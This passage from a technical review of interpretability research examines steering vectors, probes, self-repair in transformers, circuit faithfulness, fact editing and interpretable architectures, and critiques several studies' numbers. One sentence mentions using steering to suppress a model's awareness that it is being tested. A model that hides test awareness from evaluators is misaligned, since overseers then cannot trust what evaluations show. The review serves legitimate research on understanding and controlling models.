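|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5% | 25.7% |
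| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Examples and intervention | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention, and combining the two added only two points over the examples alone. The intervention also hardly changed how often the model ranked a true answer first. A stronger intervention made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, so its strength has to balance truth against usefulness.

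There is some evidence that the effect goes beyond TruthfulQA. With no further tuning, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Li and colleagues don't report results for a random direction on these tests, but on TruthfulQA a random direction raised the combined score by less than a point.

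In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and other broad concepts. For truthfulness, they prompted the model with a statement and asked how much truth it contained. They took differences between the activations for pairs of statements and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They called this direction a *reading vector*, and needed labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end meant "true".

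On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-Chat 70B ranked the true answer first 29.9% of the time. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy to 69.8% by choosing the answer that scored highest along the reading vector, but they reached 59.2% just by prompting the model to rate how true each answer was. Most of the knowledge that the reading vector brought out in the 70B model could therefore be obtained by prompting. This was not true of the 7B model, where the ratings gave 32.2% and the best reading vector gave 58.9%.

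These numbers measure how well representations can be read, and Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading them may not work for controlling them. For control they preferred a *contrast vector*. They run each input under two opposing instructions, such as to be truthful and to be untruthful, and add the difference between the activations. This worked considerably better than the reading vector, which pushes every input the same way, but it needs extra computation for each answer. To avoid that computation, they also trained small additions to the weights that imitate the effect. Their best reported improvement from controlling honesty was 18.1 points on TruthfulQA. A contrast vector is in effect an amplified instruction, so its success is weak evidence that a direction found by reading can control a model.

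### Why a good classifier can be a poor control

Li and colleagues compared several steering directions on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength for each. Without steering, the combined score was 30.5%. The direction learned by a probe trained to separate true from false answers raised it to 34.8%, less than the 42.3% reached with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

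For example, suppose one entry of an activation is a concept plus noise, $a = c + n$, and another is the noise alone, $b = n$. The best classifier computes $a - b$, which recovers $c$ exactly, so the probe's direction is $(1, -1)$. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is $(1, 0)$, because the noise averages out. Steering along the probe's direction raises $a$ but also lowers $b$. The concept never lowers $b$ in ordinary text, and later layers may react to that change in unrelated ways. With thousands of entries, a probe can use many such corrections.

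Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found the same split between reading and control on a much larger scale in *AxBench*. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. In the detection task, a method scores passages by whether a concept is present. AUROC measures the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

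In the steering task, the model follows an ordinary instruction while the method makes it bring in the concept. Another language model rates the response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores nothing.

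| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe, ReFT-r1 and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. For sparse autoencoders, choosing the feature that best detects the concept made detection much better and steering slightly worse. Detection is also easy here, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

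Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction that can both detect a concept and steer the model reasonably well. The direction is useful for steering because it is trained to make the model produce the wanted responses as well as to detect the concept. Even so, ReFT-r1 fell further behind prompting in the larger model, where the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07 and the score for ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

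Prompting has a natural advantage in AxBench because a model trained to follow instructions can easily mention a bridge when told to. But one can't simply ask for a fact that the model fails to express. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about steering as a general means of control than about steering as a way to recover hidden knowledge.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later improved the result for sparse autoencoders, coming close to the LoRA score on AxBench by using labelled data to choose and name the features. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features or describing them badly. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and needing labels removes some of the appeal of a method designed to find concepts without them.

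### Steering that works on average

A steering vector can work well on average and still fail on many individual questions. Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets, each about one behaviour or trait, and measured the effect on each question separately. In many datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions.

Part of the variation comes from the format of the questions. For some behaviours, the vector worked much better when the wanted answer was B, and for others when it was A, even though the training questions were balanced. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter doesn't help, because that preference affects the answer but not how far steering moves it. In many datasets, Tan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation.

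Behaviours that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty seems to come largely from the behaviour or its dataset. Vectors usually worked after a change to the prompt, such as an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, but less well on average. They transferred worst when the new prompt had already changed the model's behaviour considerably. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

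All of these tests used multiple-choice questions about traits, and some of the traits may not correspond to anything definite inside the model. Da Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by using simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or a translation, that a model can perform when the prompt includes examples. If the activations contain the task, a vector taken from a prompt with examples should make the model do the task without them.

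They tested two ways of doing this. To build a *function vector*, they used activation patching on prompts with ten examples to find the attention heads that matter most for the task, then summed those heads' average outputs. They added this vector to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. A *task vector* is simply the residual stream from one layer of a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the residual stream at the same layer of the new prompt.

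Da Silva and colleagues tried these methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
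| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The second row is optimistic because it takes the best result over every layer, eight strengths and up to eight choices for the number of heads. For a 32-layer model, that means as many as 2,048 settings. Each task had only 50 test words, so some of those settings will have scored well by luck.

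The best layer and the number of heads needed varied widely between models and tasks. In GPT-J, a model from the original work on function vectors, about ten heads were enough. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. However, task vectors worked fairly well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

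The problem here is that the fifth premise can fail when researchers apply a method to a new model, even if the third is true of the model on which they developed it. Function vectors come from a causal test, so researchers did not mistake a readable signal for a cause.

### Correcting missed medical emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether steering can bring out knowledge that a model has but does not express. The study used 400 patient messages and case notes, of which three physicians judged 144 to describe a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The models assessed each case in free text, and a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider".

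Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues call this 53-point difference a "knowledge-action gap" and tried four ways to close it.

The first method used a different model, Steerling-8B, which detected 51 hazards. It passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can set. The other three methods acted on Qwen. One raised the activations of 20 sparse autoencoder features that were more active in hazardous cases. The last two, which the paper calls activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", added a direction to the residual stream.

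| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
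| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that language models have near-perfect knowledge of the task but that current methods can't reliably turn it into correct answers. The data support only weaker versions of both claims.

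#### How much did the model know?

The gap of 53 points is between an AUROC and a detection rate, which are different quantities. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and Qwen 70%, a gap of 26 points. Some of this gap arose because the program that searched the replies missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so at least 40 of the 79 hazards that the methods were supposed to correct may not have been misses.

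The probe's score also needs a closer look, because the cases came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them for the study, and the other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. The written half contains 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that detected only the source of the text, and knew nothing about medicine, would have an AUROC of

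$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83.$$

The paper reports Qwen's own detection rates for each half (47% of the written hazards and 3 of the 12 real ones), but gives the probe's score only for both halves together. That combined score still limits how poorly the probe could have done within each half. There are 36,864 ways to pair a hazardous case with a benign one, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranked about 680 of these pairs wrongly. If all 680 were among the 8,976 pairs within the written half, the AUROC there would still be about 0.92, so the source of the text can't explain the result. But if all of them were among the 2,256 pairs of real messages, the AUROC there would be only 0.70, so the probe might be mediocre on the kind of text that matters in practice.

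Even a true separation between hazardous and benign cases may not reflect much knowledge. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in the prompt, and the AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, the lowest layer they tested. An average that early in the network contains little more than which words occur. The obvious control is a classifier that counts words, like the one that did so well on AxBench. If it also scored around 0.96, the probe would mainly be detecting words like "overdose" in the message, rather than a judgement that the model had reached but failed to act on.

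#### How well did steering work?

Activation patching and the separator vector are nearly the same intervention. Both subtract the average activation for hazards that Qwen missed from the average for those it caught, scale the difference to length one and add it at the last position, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At strength 5 their net gains were 11 and 10 cases, so the study in effect compares three methods.

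Neither of them uses the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.98, and the separator vector is only moderately similar to it (cosine similarity 0.50). So nobody has tested whether that direction would control Qwen's answers. The separator vector may also partly encode wording, because its "missed" cases include many in which Qwen gave suitable advice in the wrong phrases.

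Adding the separator vector at strength 10 raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 (45% to 56%). The net gain rose from 0 cases at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, with no increase in losses. The study tested no higher strengths, so a stronger push might leave fewer than 76% of misses uncorrected. A random direction made results worse at strength 5, which suggests that the choice of direction matters, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing one at strength 10.

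However, the paper describes no held-out cases for this vector, so it seems to have been tested on the same hazards used to build it. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate under steering. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everybody would correct many misses and lose few detections. Visual contrastive decoding had a similar effect on LLaVA, which said "yes" more often whether or not the object was there. Running the 256 benign cases with the vector switched on would show whether steering raises false alarms.

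Steering may not have caused the small changes at strength 1. Qwen's baseline answers came from random sampling, whereas the steered ones used greedy decoding, and that difference alone can change a few answers either way. The random direction also produced about as many changes as the two real ones.

The sparse autoencoder result is weak evidence about the method in general. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. A sparse autoencoder should describe each token with few features, but this one used 1,455 on average. Many of the 3,695 features flagged as related to hazards may simply distinguish a physician's writing from a real message.

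It is also strange that the intervention changed none of the 144 classifications. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it. But they were replacing the residual stream with an imperfect reconstruction, which should have altered a few classifications even if they had not raised the hazard features. Raising random features had no effect either. More likely, the change was extremely small or never reached the model. Comparing the logits with and without the intervention would test this.

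The Steerling experiment gives the clearest negative result because it had a proper control. Setting random concepts to zero did about as well as setting hazard concepts to zero, and both did more harm than good. It's also hard to see why removing the concept of a hazard should help a model find one. More than 99.9% of the concept values were below 0.01, so most of the model's computation seems to happen outside the concepts. Every concept in Steerling has a readable name, but the names didn't make these concepts useful for steering the model.

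### When a readable direction is also a usable control

Some of the failures are predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual activation differences used to compute a vector point in similar directions, measured by their average cosine similarity with the vector. It also tends to work better when the activations for the two kinds of behaviour are more clearly separated.

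The first of these results helps explain why steering had the opposite of its intended effect on so many questions in Tan and colleagues' study. If showing a behaviour changes the activations in much the same way for every question, adding the average difference should work for all of them. If it changes them in one way for 60% of the questions and in the opposite way for the rest, the average follows the majority and steers the other 40% the wrong way. A researcher can compute both measures from just the activations used to build the vector, before steering the model.

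A direction that separates two sets of activations does not necessarily work when added to a model's activations, as the probes on AxBench show. It is much more likely to work if it matches how the activations change when the model behaves as wanted, which is why the difference between averages beat the probe's direction in both direct comparisons. But later layers must also use the information at that place, and measuring how readable it is cannot establish that they do. Testing this requires adding the direction on inputs that were not used to find it and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

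Prompting usually works better than steering when a prompt can achieve the same result. Steering is more attractive when prompting isn't realistic, for instance when researchers want to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. It is also more attractive when a model's activations separate true from false but its answers to direct questions don't, as with Zou and colleagues' 7B model.

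Sometimes it isn't necessary to control the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as a separate monitor that flags possible hazards for a human to review. The third premise would then be irrelevant, since a monitor only has to read the activations, not change them. The monitor would still have to work on real patient messages, and the 200 in the study included only 12 hazards, too few to show whether it does.

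## Redundancy and self-repair: why the located component may be the wrong place to act

A researcher can find the right component and change it exactly as intended, yet see little effect because other parts of the network offset the change. This offsetting, called self-repair, makes the fourth premise fail within a single forward pass.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.6. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe such cases with two terms from causal analysis. The *direct effect* of a change is what it would do to the output if every other component kept its ordinary value. The *total effect* also includes the responses of later components:

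$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m), \qquad \mathrm{TE} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m).$$

Here $Y$ is the logit, $z$ is the head's ordinary output, and $z'$ is its replacement. The other components ordinarily output $m$, and they output $m'$ after responding to the replacement. In the example, the direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, so later components added 1.4 to the logit.

Two arrangements can produce these numbers. A *backup* component adds nothing while the head works and adds 1.4 when the head is removed. An *erasing* component cancels 70% of whatever the head adds, so it subtracts 1.4 in every ordinary run and nothing when the head is removed.

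| | With a backup | With erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 |
| Head removed | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Head's output doubled | 4.0 + 0 = 4.0 | 4.0 − 2.8 = 1.2 |

Removing the head produces a drop of 0.6 with either a backup or erasure, so an ablation can't distinguish them. But doubling the head's output to strengthen a useful behaviour would add 2.0 with a backup and only 0.6 with erasure.

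### How much of the damage models repair

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth, and when layer 23's output was replaced, almost all of the repair came from the late MLPs.

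Models can repair damage they never encounter in use, which is surprising. The Chinchilla model does this even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and was an earlier guess at the cause.

Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while the models processed ordinary text. Models from several families still compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads. This repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, and the model predicted the next token better without the head. We therefore can't estimate the likely result of changing a head by reducing its direct effect by a fixed proportion.

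Part of the repair requires no response from any other component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, which amplifies everything that remains. If the new factor is $S'$, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DE}.$$

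Suppose the answer's logit in the earlier example was 16 and the factor falls enough to make $S/S' = 1.03$. The change is then $0.03 \times 16 - 1.03 \times 2.0 = -1.58$, so rescaling alone supplies 0.42 of the 1.4. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling contributes around 30%, but they describe this once as a share of the head's direct effect and elsewhere as a share of the repair, and they treat it as a rough indication. Some of the apparent repair is thus a side effect of the experiment, and the amount depends on how one removes the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting its output to zero shortened the vector on every token they examined, while substituting its output from other text did so on 91% of them.

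Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it does, namely a constant opposition much like erasure. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their ordinary value ($\lambda = 1$), through the midpoint between a true statement and its false twin ($\lambda = 0$), to their value for the twin ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much various later components contributed to the correct verdict.

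A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. Most of the later components followed a straight line instead:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the response at two settings in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A component on such a line can look dormant in an ordinary run, although it responds to the signal in the same way throughout. For example, with $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, it contributes 0 in an ordinary run and 1 when the signal is gone.

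If this is right, later components offset even a small edit in proportion to its size. Most of the evidence concerns components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Seven followed a line, all with negative slopes. The experiments only weakened or reversed the signal, so they did not test what happens when an engineer amplifies it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's study. One likely reason is that replacing a neuron's value with its value from an almost identical sentence changes the vector's length less than removing a whole head does.

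Cancellation also occurs without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both are equally long, the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, and in OLMo 7B it appeared only partway through training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that this helps explain why steering needs such large interventions, like the fifteen standard deviations Li and colleagues used.

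### Backups in small and large models

The best-known backups are among the heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. The usual measure is the margin, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three heads changed the margin by only 0.28 from its usual 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

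Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find backups before acting on a component. They remove the main heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than it did in the intact model. This measure distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed three unrelated heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method detects backups for particular heads rather than a general reaction to damage. It needs only two runs per candidate, but the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

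The amount of repair depends on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sentence to compare six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. It removes enough of each model's copying heads to take away roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect, then repeats the test with the main backup and suppressing heads held at their ordinary outputs, which blocks much of the repair.

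| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall in margin | Fall with those heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means the margin grew. The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and slightly more, while in the three larger ones more than half of it reached the output. This is partly because the small models have more suppression to release. In the 410M model, certain heads always lower the predicted name's logit, by about 1.1 in total, and they lower it less when the copying heads are removed. In the 12B model, such heads lower it by only 0.2 even before the removal. The larger models still have useful backups, as the last column shows, but their net effect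 is smaller.

Repair also occurs after milder damage than removal. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten copying heads in the 410M model to four bits with a deliberately poor rounding method, the heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. With a better method, the share of the loss that reached the output was 55% in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model.

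Testing a fix on a small model could therefore mislead an engineer. Weakening a harmful head may do nothing at 410 million parameters and work well at 12 billion, and a compression method that seems safe in the small model may damage the large one. But the study covers only one kind of sentence, and size isn't the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model repaired about 70% of the damage on factual questions.

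### How patching disturbs the circuit it evaluates

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. To check a proposed circuit, they replace the signals from everything outside it and measure its *faithfulness*, how closely the output still matches the full model's. But the components inside the circuit then receive inputs they would not get in an ordinary run, so they may behave differently.

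Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They made pairs of equal-sized circuits by swapping parts of known circuits for other components, then checked which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. On a task that involves completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs that zeros ranked wrongly, the worse circuit scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

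Circuits found by four automatic search methods had the same problem. Even with signals from other prompts, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues then corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent errors by restoring some of the signals from the ordinary run. This is good evidence that the unnatural inputs contribute to the errors. But their own measure of behaviour also involves replacing signals outside the circuit, so it isn't a completely independent standard.

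### Locating a fact and editing it

Even a correct location may be a poor guide to where to intervene. The best-known evidence comes from *causal tracing*, a denoising method for locating facts. Researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model loses the fact, then restore one activation at a time to see which brings the answer back. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced ROME, used causal tracing to argue for editing MLPs in the middle layers.

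Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the tracing results for each fact with the success of edits at different layers. The tracing results gave essentially no indication of which layer was best to edit when the aim was to replace one fact with another. They helped predict success in one of several variants of the task, but even there the choice of layer predicted it far better. Some layers were good places to edit regardless of the tracing results for a given fact.

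One plausible reason is that tracing finds an activation that carries enough information to restore an answer, whereas an edit needs only a place from which it can write a strong enough signal into the residual stream. Later layers can read that signal regardless of where the original fact came from.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from components that merely have a large effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components worked better across question formats, and further training was less able to restore the old knowledge. Location may therefore matter little for producing a new answer but more for removing the old one.

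*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places in a model could change its behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the relevant computation normally happens at the edited place.

### Correcting the bottleneck in a chain of models

A similar question arises when several language models work in sequence. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service agent with four modules, which rewrite the customer's request, make a plan, choose the next tool (the router) and write the reply. They replaced each module's output in turn with a stronger model's and reran the later steps. An automated judge scored the failures. Replacing the router's output lowered the failure score most, by 1.02, compared with 0.82 for the planner,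 0.59 for the reply writer and 0.36 for the rewriter.

Yoon and Kim then tried to improve the router by adding five examples of mistakes and their corrections to its prompt. They did the same for the rewriter. The table shows the change in the failure score, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Examples for the router | Examples for the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
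| Qwen3-32B | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

Correcting the supposed bottleneck made two of the three agents worse. For those two, the difference between the router and the rewriter was statistically significant, but the rewriter's improvement alone was not.

When Yoon and Kim replaced the router's choice with the correct one, the failure score fell by 2.0 for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 for Llama 4 Scout, more than with any other repair. This makes it hard to believe their suggestion that the later modules had adapted to the router's typical errors and were disrupted when it was corrected, since modules that relied on those errors should have done worse. More likely, the examples led the router to choose worse tools. For Qwen3-32B, they even came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. It seems that the router was a good place to intervene, but that the third premise failed because the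 examples did not change the router's behaviour as intended.

### Constraints that models escape

Some architectural fixes try to make a model easier to understand by ruling out a way of computing that researchers find hard to read.

Anthropic tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things because the model spreads many features over the same neurons. The new activation function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by a softmax over the whole layer:

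$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

SoLU favours features that use a single neuron. For example, in a layer with eight neurons, a pattern with one neuron at 4 and the rest at zero has the same length as a pattern with four neurons at 2 and the rest at zero. SoLU keeps 89% of the length of the first pattern but only 22% of the second.

More neurons became interpretable, but the models performed worse. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU. This step subtracts the average and rescales what remains, which can undo SoLU's penalty on spread-out features. After SoLU, the spread-out pattern has four neurons at 0.44 and four at zero. Normalisation turns these into +1 and −1, the same values it would have produced without SoLU. The penalty still works when a strong single-neuron feature is also active, but otherwise a spread-out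 feature can pass through at full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their fix made some features easier to read while hiding others.

*Concept bottleneck models* impose a stricter constraint. They first score an input on concepts with names, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and then compute the answer from those scores alone. A user should be able to see why the model chose "zebra" and correct a wrong score. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that many recent versions for images don't work like this. They compute the concept scores with one matrix and the answer with another:

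$$\text{answer scores} = W_f\,(W_c\, h) = (W_f W_c)\, h,$$

where $h$ is the image's vector. The two matrices together amount to a single one, so the second can largely undo the first if there are enough concepts. Such a model can learn the same classifier whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and the model still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a benchmark with 100 categories.

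Their remedy is a nonlinear step in the part that computes the concept scores, which makes the choice of concepts affect accuracy. A score may still carry more than its name suggests, because small differences in its value can convey other information. Some designers also add unnamed neurons to recover lost accuracy. These *side channels* openly let the model bypass the concepts, so the list of concepts explains only part of the answer.

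### What interpretable architectures cost

The newest designs build the constraint into large-scale training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, the model in which Basu and colleagues found hazard concepts no more useful for steering than random ones. Its concept layer contains about 4% of the parameters. Across training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, adding this layer made performance slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because Steerling also had less training, that comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer, so the smaller controlled runs are better evidence.

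Steerling's constraint may reduce performance very little partly because predictions can also draw on a part of the representation that its named concepts don't cover. Madsen and colleagues found that more of the prediction went through the concepts as the models grew, which is encouraging. Removing everything outside the named concepts and measuring the loss in performance would show how much the model depends on it.

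The ParityTransformer is more restrictive and takes much more compute to train. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) describe a model in which the input to every MLP must be a combination of a few features from a large fixed set. At 1.3 billion parameters, it needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that, with the extra work per token included, it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model. They cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for another approach, which forces most weights to zero.

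The ParityTransformer did at least as well as an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder on tests of steering and precise causal changes. Its features also can't be products of a tool applied after training, because they are the MLPs' only input. The constraint applies only to the MLPs, so attention could still move information in forms the features don't capture.

A third approach targets self-repair itself. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained a six-layer model to predict the next token at every layer, and compared it with a control of the same architecture trained only on its final prediction. Per-layer training was meant to make each layer contribute to the prediction, with less left to later layers. Removing two heads that track names and other entities lowered the probability of correct capitalisation by 11.4% in the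 per-layer model and 2.1% in the control.

Kerce reports effects 5 to 23 times larger in the new model than in the control across three tasks, but the evidence is thin. The capitalisation test has only eight cases, and elsewhere the paper gives 2.7% and 0.7% for the same comparison. The factor of 23 comes from an average effect of 1.15%, whose confidence interval includes zero. On a pronoun test, removing the entity heads had a larger effect in the control (3.3%) than in the new model (0.2%). Kerce interprets this as a sign that the new model divides the tasks more cleanly between its heads, and warns that less redundancy may make a model less robust.

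## Feeding late-layer results back to early layers for two-step questions

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass. A fault can also stop mattering because a larger or better-trained model no longer has it, or because the model writes out its intermediate results. Questions that combine two facts are a good test of both possibilities. Researchers have described a specific fault in how models answer these questions and tried a repair much like the connection the engineer imagined for "Texas". Newer models are much better at such questions.

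*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. When a model does this without writing "John Lennon", researchers call it *latent* multi-step reasoning.

### Where the two steps happen

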